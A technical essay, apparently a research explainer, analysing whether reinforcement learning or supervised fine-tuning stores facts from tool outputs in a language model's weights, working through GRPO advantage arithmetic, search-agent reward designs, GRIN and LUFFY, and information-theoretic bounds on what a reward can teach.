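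Cancellation probably can't explain the whole failure. Yuan and colleagues noticed that the untrained 8-billion-parameter model often wrote names like `zwc.mean` even when shown the correct one. If two of the four failing solutions used such names, the net push on `kocito` would be +2, compared with +4 in the SFT-like version. Halving the push should slow learning, but it wouldn't obviously stop it.

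GRPO also loses the training signal when all solutions in a group earn the same reward, because their advantages are then zero. On an easy task with the documentation in view, all eight solutions might pass. SFT would then train on the name eight times, and GRPO not at all. Yuan and colleagues do not report how many groups had equal rewards, and their appendices don't mention treating these groups differently.

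In the ablation with signed advantages, training on thousands of failed solutions could also have damaged the model in general. Each run restored one ingredient, so this one apparently had negative advantages without clipping. When training directly lowers a token's log-probability, the downward push stays close to full strength however unlikely the token becomes. In ordinary GRPO, the probability ratio shrinks as the token becomes less likely, which weakens the push, and clipping then stops it. This run apparently lacked both limits. Testing the model with the documentation restored would show whether it had failed to store the names or could no longer write working programs, but the researchers report such a test only for the SFT models.

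The ablation shows that the form of the objective matters a great deal when the training text is roughly the same. It is weaker evidence about the effects of clipping or negative advantages in ordinary on-policy training.

### A fully on-policy version

A strictly on-policy closed run would be simpler to analyse. The model would write its solutions without documentation, so it would have to produce a name like `kocito` unaided before any reward could reinforce it. In the researchers' baseline test, the untrained model failed all 64 attempts at each of the 259 single-function tasks. Every advantage would therefore be zero, and training would never begin, with or without clipping.

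*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a behaviour has to succeed before reinforcement learning picks it up. The researchers trained models with 1.3 to 85 million parameters from scratch on a puzzle game in which a key usually opens a chest. Occasionally the lock has changed, and the model has to switch to another tool after a few failures. From the model's probabilities before reinforcement learning, they calculated the expected number of groups of attempts with at least one winning switch. When that number was about 10, one in ten runs learned to switch. Half did at about 35, and nine in ten at about 80.

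None of 90 runs learned the switch when it appeared in at most 1 in 232 of the relevant decisions in the pre-training games. Reinforcement learning reduced the small probability the models had given it by between a quarter and a half. At 1 in 232, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch with four to eight times as much training. The thresholds are specific to that game and won't carry over to a language model, but the dependence on observed successes should. An invented function name is much harder to learn than a rare switch, because its starting probability is so low that no realistic amount of training would produce enough successes. In *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026), plain GRPO also averaged only 1.83 per cent on another set of facts that the model lacked.

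### What reinforcement learning added after SFT

Once closed SFT had taught the model some names, reinforcement learning raised its single-function score from 39.6 to 54.4. This stage used standard GRPO, which includes both supposed obstacles, clipping and negative advantages, so they don't in general destroy newly stored names. The more important difference is probably that the model could now write many of the names without help, which gave reinforcement learning successes to reinforce.

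Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash classify 100 failed programs from each stage. Calling a method that zwc arrays don't have caused 37 per cent of the failures after SFT and 10 per cent after reinforcement learning. Getting a function's inputs wrong rose from 29 to 31 per cent of failures, and inventing a function rose from 23 to 33 per cent. But fewer programs failed after reinforcement learning. If the samples are typical of the single-function tasks, invented functions caused about 14 per cent of all attempts to fail before reinforcement learning and 15 per cent after it, while the share that failed because of missing methods fell from about 22 per cent to 5.

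Most of the gain therefore came from using the library more carefully. In one example, a program rounds up a list of numbers and then crashes when it calls `.sum()` on the result, because zwc arrays have no such method. The later version uses Python's built-in `sum` instead. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning cannot correct names that SFT stored wrongly. Their examples leave room for doubt, because in both before-and-after pairs they print, the later program also calls a different zwc function. Reinforcement learning may have changed which of its stored names the model preferred for a given operation.

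### Training on tasks the model invents

The researchers also tested Absolute Zero, a 2025 method in which a model invents its own tasks and learns to solve them by reinforcement learning. It scored zero. To check whether poor tasks caused this, they had the 8-billion-parameter model write its own questions and test cases from the documentation, then trained it on its solutions with SFT. Closed SFT on this material scored 22.5 per cent on single-function tasks and 8.7 per cent on the harder ones, while open SFT again scored zero on both. They take this as evidence that self-written tasks are good enough and that reinforcement learning caused the failure. The comparison only suggests this, because the two procedures differ in more than the training objective.

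The closed SFT result matters more for the restatement channel than the failure of Absolute Zero does. The model stored the function names in its weights by training on text it had written after reading a document. This required neither a stronger expert nor training on the document itself, provided that the document was removed from the context during training.

Variety in the questions also helped. When Yuan and colleagues cut the number of distinct questions, the model learned more slowly and ended with a lower score. Cutting the number of solutions per question made little difference. By analogy, a model might store a record more easily when many different users' questions lead to it than when the same question leads to it repeatedly. However, the experiment did not vary how many questions concerned a particular function.

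### What the zeros mean for tool training

An ordinary tool-using episode resembles the open condition, because the search result is still in the context when the model restates the founding year, both in writing the episode and in training on it. In the open condition, neither SFT nor reinforcement learning stored anything the test could measure at any of the three model sizes. The gap between the methods, 39.6 against 0, appeared only after the researchers deleted the document, so it is not a good estimate of how much more SFT stores in the weights during normal tool training.

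The open scores of zero rule out substantial storage, but not a small amount. The model had no successes in 1,295 attempts (five at each of 259 tasks), which puts its true success rate below about 0.2 per cent if the attempts were independent. But to succeed, the model has to write an exact nonsense string and a working program around it. Suppose a name has three tokens, and training raises the probability of each from 0.001 to 0.05. The model would then write the full name about once in 8,000 tries, and its score would most likely still be zero. Comparing the log-probability of the correct name before and after training would reveal such a change.

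A founding year is a more sensitive test than a function name because it is a familiar string that a model will sometimes write by chance, so even a modest rise in its probability would change the closed-book score. Function names may also be easier or harder for a model to store than encyclopaedic facts. A programming task describes an operation and the model has to supply the name, whereas a question about Quillmere Optics already includes the company's name.

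The SFT solutions also appear to come from the model being trained, with the incorrect ones removed, rather than from an expert. In the open condition they therefore lack the surprising text found in expert trajectories, and the zero for open SFT is weak evidence about whether imitating a stronger model's tool use stores facts in the weights. Running the open condition again with solutions from a stronger model would test this directly. The models were also small (1.7 to 8 billion parameters), and larger ones may store facts from fewer examples.

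Reinforcement learning with a document in view can still raise scores on tests where the document is absent. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model learned to solve problems with a textbook available as a tool, and its accuracy without the book or the tool rose from 55.7 to 71.7 per cent. The paper attributes the gain to stronger problem-solving in general. The model could already solve more than half of the problems unaided, so the rise is compatible with the zeros for zwc, where the untrained model knew none of the names.

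Some tool training may unintentionally come to resemble the closed condition. Long episodes can fill the model's context, and a developer might save space by deleting old search results while keeping the model's notes about them. If a later turn restates a fact from a deleted result and the notes don't contain it, the model can't copy the fact from its context. Training on that turn would then tend to store the fact in the weights, much as closed SFT did with the names in zwc.

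## When stating the fact earns the reward

A short calculation shows that training a model on its own rollouts makes it more or less likely, on average, to restate a fact only if the rollouts that state the fact score differently from the ones that don't.

Let $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability of a whole episode $y$ given the question $x$, including the tool's replies. Suppose every episode earns the same reward $c$. The average policy gradient is then

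$$\mathbb{E}\big[c\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = c\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} = c\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = c\,\nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible episodes add up to 1 whatever the weights are. Shi, Kou and Zhou found a zero average for a model trained on its own unfiltered samples, which is the case $c = 1$.

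With a reward $R$ that varies, subtracting its mean $\bar{R}$ therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - \bar{R})\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta\big] = \text{Cov}\big(R,\ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta\big)$$

Only the covariance between the reward and the text survives. For a single token it takes a simple form. Suppose the model is about to write a year, and writes "1987" with probability $p$. Let $r_1$ be the average reward of rollouts that write 1987 at this point, and $r_0$ the average reward of rollouts that write something else. The average push on the logit of "1987" is

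$$p\,(1-p)\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

If stating the year makes no difference to the score, $r_1 = r_0$ and the push is zero at any value of $p$. The question about the founding year doesn't ask for the head office, which is in Leith. Some rollouts might still mention it, and "Leith" would gain a little if those rollouts happened to be the successful ones in their group, but it could just as easily lose in the next group. Over many groups these changes cancel, unless rollouts that quote more of the passage also tend to answer correctly. In SFT, an expert's passing mention of Leith gives the word a push of $1-p$ on every pass through the data, whether or not it helps answer the question.

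### Eight attempts at the founding year

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the Quillmere question, and every attempt retrieves the right record. Six copy 1987 and succeed, while two misread the record, write 1978 and fail. The mean reward is 0.75 and the population standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73.

If the year is the only thing that separates success from failure, the average push on "1987" in this group is 0.43. Three quarters of that push comes from the two failures, because pushing down a likely wrong token pushes up its main competitor. SFT would give the year a push of 0.25 if the model copied it from an expert's text at the same probability of 0.75. A model that still makes mistakes can get more training on a copied fact from its own rollouts than from imitation.

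| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Average push on "1987" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

So rewarding restatement can train the fact into the weights while some rollouts succeed and others fail, but it largely stops doing so once the model copies reliably. If the model copies the year correctly 98 per cent of the time, all eight rollouts succeed in about 85 per cent of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Such groups become more common as training goes on. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), which trained models to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter, the share of questions with all 16 sampled answers correct rose during reinforcement learning.

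The closing is less abrupt than the last row suggests. In the other 15 per cent of groups, dividing by a small standard deviation makes a rare misreading count heavily, so the push averaged over all groups is still about 0.05. SFT's push on the same token would be 0.02. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't obviously train the copied token less than SFT does when the score depends on the fact, though it trains much less on facts that don't affect the score.

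Either way, training in this example pushes the model to raise $p_{\text{copy}}$, which it can do just by reading records more carefully. How much training affects closed-book recall depends on what the developer rewards.

### Paying only for the right answer

The usual reward checks only the final answer. If that answer restates the fact, as it does here, every successful rollout has to contain the fact. The pressure to store it may still be weaker than this suggests, because in real search training most of the difference between success and failure probably comes from something other than stating the fact.

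In *Search and Refine During Think*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) counted how often a search returned a document containing the correct answer. For three search agents, about 70 per cent of searches on simple questions did so after 100 training steps. On questions that need several linked facts, the rate for the two older agents levelled off between 30 and 40 per cent. Many rollouts must therefore have failed because the search engine never returned the answer.

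In such a group, the successful rollouts differ from the others in their search queries. The copied year also receives the advantage of +0.58, but the model already gives it a probability of 0.98, so the push on it is only 0.012. Most of the update goes to the query, where the model had several plausible options, so the model learns how to find a founding year.

### Paying for evidence in the reasoning

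Some developers add a reward for stating useful evidence before the answer. Shi, Li and colleagues built AutoRefine, an agent that must summarise the retrieved documents after each search. A rollout earns up to 1 for word overlap between its answer and the correct one. If there is no overlap but the summaries contain the whole correct answer, the rollout earns 0.1. The researchers exclude the retrieved documents from the training loss but include the summaries.

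A reward of 0.1 has little effect in a group with many correct answers, but it can have a large effect when every answer is wrong, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight rollouts answer wrongly, but three have the right year somewhere in their summaries. Those three get an advantage of +1.29 and the other five get −0.77, the same as if the three had answered correctly and earned 1. On hard questions, then, AutoRefine can train the model to restate the answer in its summaries as strongly as it would train it to answer correctly, where an answer-only reward would train nothing. A longer summary is also more likely to contain the answer, so the rule somewhat encourages near-verbatim copying. With search switched on, AutoRefine answered an average of 40.5 per cent of questions correctly, against 33.6 per cent for the best earlier agent. Shi, Li and colleagues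 did not test whether it remembered more with search switched off.

*Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (2025) gives wrong rollouts partial credit based on the share of known relevant entities they match. A rollout that names two of the three people in a chain of clues but gives a wrong answer scores higher than a wrong rollout that names nobody. An answer-only reward would ignore those intermediate names.

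*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) uses the opposite rule and pays for evidence only when the answer is right. With $R_0$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\hat{R}_r$ a normalised score for how well the rollout states and cites the supporting facts, the reward is

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,R_0 + \alpha\, R_0\, \hat{R}_r$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the evidence. When all eight answers are correct, the rewards can still differ. If four rollouts state all the evidence and four state half of it, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1 for any positive $\alpha$. The channel then stays open after the model has learned to answer reliably, and closes only when it also states the evidence reliably.

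In all three designs the model reads the evidence before writing it out, so the reward mostly improves reading and quoting. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model that has no search tool and must reason from memory. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, splits the reasoning into single factual claims and checks each against a knowledge base that only the checker can see. The total reward is the share of supported claims, between 0 and 1, plus a score for the answer (+2 if correct, +1 for a refusal, −1 if wrong) and a score of +1 or −1 for format.

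Although the facts had to come from the weights, this reward did not strengthen recall on SimpleQA, a set of short and difficult factual questions. One of the two models, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, answered 5 of 300 questions correctly both before and after training. Its refusals doubled from 20.3 to 40.7 per cent, and its wrong answers fell from 78.0 to 57.7 per cent. The other model went from 7 correct answers to 6. SFT raised the two models to 23 and 30 correct answers, but also made them refuse less often.

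The reward explains most of this. A model that answers correctly with probability $q$ expects $2q - (1-q)$ points from answering and 1 point from refusing, so answering is better only if $q$ is above two thirds. The evidence score is a proportion, so a rollout that makes one safe claim earns as much as one that makes ten correct ones. Ren and colleagues wanted a model that refuses when it should, and they succeeded. Their result is a reason not to assume that rewarding true statements adds facts to the weights. Such a reward encourages a model to state facts it can already state, and here it also encouraged refusals.

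### Letting the model skip the tool

The reward affects closed-book recall most directly when the model is allowed to answer without searching. The prompt then contains the question but no record, as in a closed-book test, so recall learned in training doesn't have to transfer to a different kind of prompt. Because there is no text to copy, $1-p$ is large.

Many developers encourage models to search less. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes one of the best-known methods, OTC-PO, as adding a penalty for tool use to the reinforcement-learning objective. *R1-Searcher++* (2025) adds a group reward for relying less on the search engine and a separate mechanism for memorising the search results.

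Even a small penalty for searching can have a large effect. Suppose all eight attempts at the Quillmere question succeed, six by searching once and two from memory. An answer-only reward gives every rollout an advantage of zero. With a penalty of 0.1 per search, the six searching rollouts score 0.9 and the other two score 1, so GRPO gives them advantages of −0.58 and +1.73. A penalty of 0.01 would produce the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the model writes "1987" from memory with probability 0.5, the push on the year in each of those two rollouts is 0.87, about 75 times the 0.012 that a copied year received in a successful search.

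With a penalty for searching, however, the model must learn both whether to search and which year to write when it doesn't. The reward for correctness trains the second decision whenever the model answers from memory and is sometimes right, with or without a penalty. The penalty makes such answers more frequent only if they are accurate enough. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, searching always works and the penalty is 0.1, answering from memory earns more on average only when recall is right more than nine times in ten. A model that recalls the year half the time will mostly learn to search, leaving fewer answers from memory for the reward to reinforce. Whether recall improves depends on which decision the model learns faster.

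Reward designs differ a good deal on this point:

- OTC-PO compares each rollout with the smallest number of calls among the group's correct rollouts, as *CARE-PO* (2026) points out. One lucky answer from memory therefore sets the standard for that group at zero calls.
- *SAAS* (2026) charges for searches only if the answer is fully correct. When the question needs a search, it charges only for calls beyond the minimum, so a lucky guess earns no bonus over an efficient search.
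- IKEA, whose reward *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) sets out, pays most for a correct answer without retrieval and less with each retrieval. A wrong answer earns nothing without a search and a fixed amount with one, which discourages blind guessing.

Heavy charges can backfire. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training may teach a model to avoid tools altogether, and *AdaTIR* (2026) cites a 14.2 per cent drop in exact-match accuracy for OTC on mathematics problems. A model that stops searching before it knows the answers gives the reward little correct recall to work with. (Experiments on how such agents perform without their tools come later.)

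Models can also earn rewards by answering from memory when nobody intends it. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, checked the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that most groups use as a search corpus. It lacked supporting documents needed for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. A model trained with Search-R1's answer-only reward still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once. On 831 of them, every rollout was correct, so the reward produced no gradient. The other 866, almost a tenth of the training set, had both correct and incorrect rollouts and so did produce one. Three other training methods gave between 698 and 890 such questions.

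The researchers suspect that many of these successes were guesses from memory. Others may have come from pages outside the annotated set that mention the answer, or from chance on questions with only two possible answers. When the researchers added the missing documents and retrained the models, scores with search switched on rose by 2 to 6 points. When they instead dropped the affected questions from training, results were nearly the same with either corpus, so the unanswerable questions did change what the models learned. They did not run a closed-book test before and after training on the 866 questions, which would have shown whether recall of those answers improved.

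In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to classify whether the reasoning in each rollout depended on facts in the retrieved passages. For a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 model, it did not in 16.1 per cent of all rollouts and 7.6 per cent of those with a correct answer. An answer-only reward function gives these correct answers the same reward as well-supported ones.

They then corrupted 5 per cent of the training data. For questions that the model could answer from memory, they replaced the correct search result with a misleading one, so the model had to answer from memory to earn the reward. This raised the share of unsupported reasoning to 18.2 per cent. Their own method asks the model to state whether its answer comes from the search results or from memory, and adds a reward if the answer matches the source it named. With this method, unsupported reasoning fell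 to 4.1 per cent, and the same corruption raised it only to 4.4 per cent. But a correct answer from memory still earns the full reward if the model labels it as coming from memory, so the method doesn't necessarily reduce how much the model is trained to recall facts.

As with the invented function names, the model earns these rewards only when it produces the fact unaided. A penalty for searching can strengthen a half-remembered fact, including one that an earlier training stage or a little leakage left in the weights, but it can hardly teach the model a fact that is entirely new to it.

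### Putting the right answer into the group

A developer can get around this by adding the correct answer to the group of rollouts. *From Memorization to Absorption* does so with GRIN (Golden-GRPO Injection), a method designed to store new facts in a model's weights.

GRIN trains a model in three stages, without a stronger model as a teacher. In the first, the model turns each sentence of a set of documents into questions and answers, and learns the answers by SFT. In the second, it rereads each document and writes more varied questions, some covering several facts, with a "golden" answer to each. In the third, it sees only the question and makes eight attempts to answer it, and the researchers add the golden answer as a ninth. The reward for each attempt is 0.5 for correct format, plus up to 0.5 for word overlap with the golden answer, plus 1 for containing the key term.

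The eight attempts train the model through the usual clipped objective. The golden answer $y^\star$ contributes a different term:

$$A^\star \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x,\, y^\star_{<t})$$

This is the SFT objective multiplied by the golden answer's advantage $A^\star$, with no probability ratio and no clipping. In *SE-BENCH*, restoring clipping alone brought the score down to zero. The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, without division by the standard deviation. Dividing would increase the advantage when the model is failing, not shrink it as the researchers say. With one success in nine and a reward of 1 or 0, the golden answer's advantage is 0.89 without division and 2.83 with it.

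If $k$ of the eight attempts are right, and the reward is simply 1 or 0,

$$A^\star = \frac{8-k}{9}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\frac{k+1}{9}$$

When all eight attempts fail, $A^\star$ is 0.89 and each attempt has an advantage of −0.11, so the update is close to ordinary SFT on the golden answer. When six attempts are right, $A^\star$ falls to 0.22, and each correct attempt has that same advantage. When all eight are right, every advantage is zero and training on that question stops, so the reward mainly determines how long the model keeps imitating the golden answer.

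### Why the probability ratio gets in the way

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already added an outside answer to the group. Its method, LUFFY, trains on seven of the model's own solutions to a mathematics problem and one by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. LUFFY keeps GRPO's probability ratio for the outside solution, and Appendix E of *From Memorization to Absorption* explains why this is a problem for new facts.

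The ratio divides the trained model's probability for each token by the probability the token had when it was generated. Yuan and colleagues left a similar ratio out of closed RL because it is close to zero for text the model doesn't know, which leaves almost no update however large the advantage. With the ratio included, failed attempts still have negative advantages, so the model keeps unlearning its wrong answers without learning the right one. GOLF, another method analysed in the appendix, uses almost the same ratio that Yuan and colleagues left out, with a helpful hint in place of the documentation.

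The appendix leaves out part of LUFFY. For the outside solution, Yan and colleagues set the author's probability to 1 for convenience and dropped clipping. They also noticed that training reinforced tokens that already had high probability and ignored the rest, so they replaced the ratio $r$ with $r/(r+0.1)$. The next table applies their gradient formula to a single token with an advantage of 1.

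| Probability of the token | GRIN (same as SFT) | Plain ratio | LUFFY's adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.069 |

The adjustment makes the push on a very unlikely token about ten times stronger, but the push is still only a hundredth of GRIN's. LUFFY works best on tokens to which the model gives a low but not tiny probability. That suits mathematical reasoning, where the model can already produce most of the steps. An unknown date or name is often as unlikely as the token in the first row.

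### What GRIN stored

The researchers tested GRIN on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Their benchmark of new facts, BLANK, has 776 documents. Each is either a Wikipedia-style page from after the model's training or an older passage with questions the model could not answer. The correct answers are single facts, sets of two to four facts, or conclusions that combine facts, such as someone's age when they took a job. The model answers without the documents, except in the last row. All figures are percentages.

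| Method | Single fact | Several facts | Inference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.43 | 1.02 | 0.55 | 4.33 |
| Plain GRPO in the third stage | 5.28 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 1.83 |
| SFT in the third stage | 27.57 | 5.46 | 9.29 | 14.11 |
| LUFFY in the third stage | 35.19 | 9.56 | 16.39 | 20.38 |
| GRIN | 52.49 | 21.16 | 31.69 | 35.11 |
| Self-Tuning (a separate SFT-based method) | 54.54 | 11.43 | 7.10 | 24.30 |
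| No training, document in the prompt | 76.54 | 34.81 | 36.61 | 49.32 |

Plain GRPO finished below the untrained model. The paper attributes this to the lack of any learning signal, but that can't be the full explanation. The plain GRPO run apparently started from the same SFT stage as the others, and without a signal it would have kept whatever that stage had stored. Wrong answers could still differ in format and word overlap, so GRPO probably kept changing the weights for reasons unrelated to the facts and damaged some of the stored facts.

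Results on a second benchmark, COUNTER, fit this account. Its rewritten pages contradict the model's existing knowledge, for example by giving a false stock-exchange listing for Apple. Plain GRPO averaged 14.16 per cent, compared with 2.33 for the untrained model. GRPO could hardly have discovered false facts by sampling, so most of those the model learned must have come from the earlier SFT stage. SFT in the third stage averaged 19.38 per cent, LUFFY 29.64 and GRIN 43.65.

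GRIN's lead over SFT depends on the kind of question. Self-Tuning recalled slightly more single facts than GRIN, but GRIN did much better when the model had to combine facts. The SFT row also makes GRIN look somewhat better than it is, because the second-stage questions are noisy, and the researchers accept that this would harm SFT more than GRIN. The separate SFT-based methods levelled off on COUNTER well below GRIN after about 15 passes through the data, and extending their training to 50 passes did not close the gap.

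The KL penalty for drifting from the original model had an unusually high coefficient of 5, a thousand times the highest used in the search-training runs described earlier. GRIN still stored many facts, which is further evidence that a KL penalty is not what keeps new facts out of the weights.

Weighting by reward is therefore compatible with storing many facts, provided that the model trains on the correct text at full weight. Ordinary tool training lacks the conditions that made this possible in GRIN. GRIN begins with SFT, then supplies golden answers that the model wrote while reading a document. It trains the model on those answers with the document removed, much as closed SFT did with the invented function names. In an ordinary rollout, the search result is still in the context when the model writes the year, and nobody adds the correct answer if the search fails.

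## How much information a reward can carry into the weights

A reinforcement learning rollout ends in a single score, while an expert trajectory supplies a target for every token. In Thinking Machines Lab's September 2025 post *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman and colleagues argue that the single score tightly limits how much a model can learn from each episode. The derivation suggests that this limit doesn't cover facts copied from a tool, so it wouldn't keep reinforcement learning from storing many of them.

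### One bit per episode

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The researchers estimate that supervised fine-tuning supplies information roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, since typical training text has a loss of around one bit per token. A policy gradient depends on the reward only through the advantage, which provides about one bit per episode if the reward only indicates whether the answer is right or wrong. Reinforcement learning therefore absorbs about a thousand times less information per token when episodes are thousands of tokens long.

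Their formal version treats the reward function $R$ as the unknown that the model is trying to learn about. Let $S = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$ be the gradient of the log-probability of an episode $\tau$, and $\hat{A}$ its advantage. The update is $G = S\hat{A}$, and

$$I(G; R \mid h) \;\le\; I(S, \hat{A};\, R \mid h) \;=\; I(\hat{A}; R \mid S, h) \;\le\; H(\hat{A})$$

$I$ is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity provides about another. $H$ is entropy, the average number of bits in the advantage, and $h$ is the training history. The middle step holds because the model writes the episode before anyone scores it, so $S$ alone provides no information about $R$. If every attempt fails, as with the invented function names, the advantage has zero entropy and the model learns nothing.

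The researchers trained on about 10,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, with 32 samples for each. At one bit per sample, the whole run supplies at most about 320,000 bits. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains only a correction made from two thin matrices, called an adapter:

$$W' = W + \gamma BC$$

Here $\gamma$ is a constant, and the rank is the number of columns in $B$. At rank 1, the smallest possible, an adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has about 3 million parameters, nearly ten times the number of bits available. They predicted this would be enough. On MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, reinforcement learning with a rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights, within the noise of the runs. But in SFT on two large datasets, low-rank adapters eventually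 fell behind, apparently because they had run out of capacity.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made the adapter far smaller in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained only a few coefficients that mix fixed random matrices, and shared those coefficients across many layers. With 13 trained numbers (26 bytes), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 91 per cent on GSM8K after GRPO and 83 per cent after SFT. With 120 numbers, the scores were 95 and 84 per cent. They report that SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

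Training the 13 numbers raised the GSM8K score by either about 15 points or less than 4, depending on the baseline. The text gives the untrained model's score as 76 per cent, but the results table, which takes its baselines from another group, gives it as 88.2. The effect is clearer in the table's average over six mathematics benchmarks, which rose from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent with 13 trained numbers and to 55.2 with full training.

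Morris and colleagues' explanation relies on the same cancellation as the "Leith" example. Reinforcement learning averages out features of the text that don't affect the reward, while SFT has to store all of an expert's solution because nothing marks which parts matter.

An update of 26 bytes holds 208 bits, enough for about 20 founding years at 10 bits each. The model can't have learned many new facts from so small an update, and Morris and colleagues suggest that it already had the knowledge and mainly changed its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. But neither group's mathematics problems required new facts. The results show that reinforcement learning can work with a very small update, but a full-sized update might still store facts if the rollouts contained them.

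### Guessing the year

Suppose Quillmere Optics could have been founded in any of 1,000 years, all equally likely. The founding year then carries $\log_2 1000$, or about 10, bits of information, and one supervised example contains all of it. A model that guesses and learns only whether each guess was right needs about 1,000 attempts on average to guess the right year once.

Finding the year takes 1,000 attempts because each guess yields far less than the one-bit maximum. The answer to "Is it 1987?" is almost always no, so it provides only 0.011 bits on average. Ten yes-or-no questions that each halved the remaining years would find the answer. If every episode delivered a full bit, the 320,000 bits of the MATH run would be enough to identify about 32,000 such years. At 1,000 guesses for each one, the same run would find about 320.

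A small experiment on a personal blog, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, found roughly this scaling. The author trained small neural networks to output one fixed number between 1 and $N$. Given the number as a target, the networks learned it in 2 episodes at every $N$ tested. With only a right-or-wrong reward, they took 19 episodes for $N = 10$, 129 for $N = 100$ and 599 for $N = 500$, which extrapolates to about 1,100 for $N = 1{,}000$. The evidence is thin, because the author's total of 60 runs doesn't match the ten runs in each of nine conditions, which would make 90, and because only 3 of 120 runs converged in an attempt to repeat the experiment with language models.

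Another personal blog post, *sft v rl* (2025), relays two objections to the one-bit view. Rishabh Agarwal argues that a bit confirming a one-in-a-million success should change the weights more than a bit confirming a one-in-ten success. The arithmetic supports this, since a correct guess at the year yields all 10 bits, while a wrong one yields about 0.0014. GRPO already adjusts for rarity to some extent by giving a correct rollout a larger advantage when few others in its group succeed, but the model still has to guess correctly by chance first.

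Susan Zhang objects that the limit comes from scoring whole episodes as right or wrong, and that scoring intermediate steps or single tokens would supply more information. Thinking Machines Lab accepts this and points out that algorithms which learn to predict their observations could extract far more from an episode. For a tool-using model, the nearest equivalent would be removing the loss mask from the tool output. But more detailed scoring doesn't guarantee faster learning. The networks in the blog experiment did much worse when the reward was based on distance from the target. They took about 7,000 episodes for $N = 10$, and for larger $N$ they had not converged after 10,000.

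### When a tool supplies the year

The derivation counts what an update reveals about the reward function, which is different from what it reveals about Quillmere Optics. To count the second, let $F$ be the contents of the company's record. The information in an episode and its advantage splits into two parts:

$$I(S, \hat{A};\, F \mid h) = I(S; F \mid h) + I(\hat{A}; F \mid S, h)$$

Without a tool, the first term is zero, because the model can draw only on its weights and the question when it writes. Anything it learns about the record must come through the second term, which the entropy of the advantage still limits to about one bit.

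With a tool, the search engine puts "1987" into the context and the model copies it. The gradient of a rollout containing that token points towards "1987" and away from the other 999 years, so the first term can be as large as 10 bits. Because the search result supplies the year, the advantage only has to determine whether training moves in that direction or the opposite one, which takes one bit.

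This extension to tools is an inference from the derivation. The post's experiments use mathematics problems, where nothing outside the model supplies the answer. Morris and colleagues similarly assume that, without the rewards, rollouts contain no useful signal for the task. That is reasonable when the model writes every token from its own knowledge, but search results add outside information to a rollout.

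By the same accounting, a fact copied from a tool's output carries few bits in SFT. Thinking Machines Lab uses the total loss on a first pass through a dataset as an upper limit on the bits needed to memorise it. If the tool output is in the context and the model gives "1987" a probability of 0.98, the loss on that token is $-\log_2 0.98$, or 0.03 bits. Without the tool output, the probability might be 0.001 and the loss 10 bits. An expert's unusual phrasing might raise the first figure to 1.7 bits, but some of that information is about the phrasing, not the company. Most of SFT's thousandfold advantage per token must therefore come from the expert's reasoning and wording, not from facts copied from a tool.

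The zeros in *SE-BENCH* fit this reading. SFT with the documentation in context had a target for every token but still stored no measurable trace of the function names, so a shortage of bits in the reward can't explain why it failed.

### A signal on every token

Ordinary reinforcement learning may limit fact learning both because it gives only one score per episode and because the model rarely samples unlikely tokens. On-policy distillation separates these two limits. The model being trained, called the student, still writes the text, but a teacher model supplies its own probabilities at every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* presents the method as an alternative to rewards that teach a fixed number of bits per episode. To teach facts, a researcher can use a copy of the student as the teacher and give the copy a document that the student never sees.

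Training then reduces the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. The usual choice is reverse KL, which weights disagreements by the student's probabilities, whereas forward KL weights them by the teacher's. The gradients differ a great deal for an unknown fact. Write $p$ for the student's probability of "1987" and $q$ for the teacher's:

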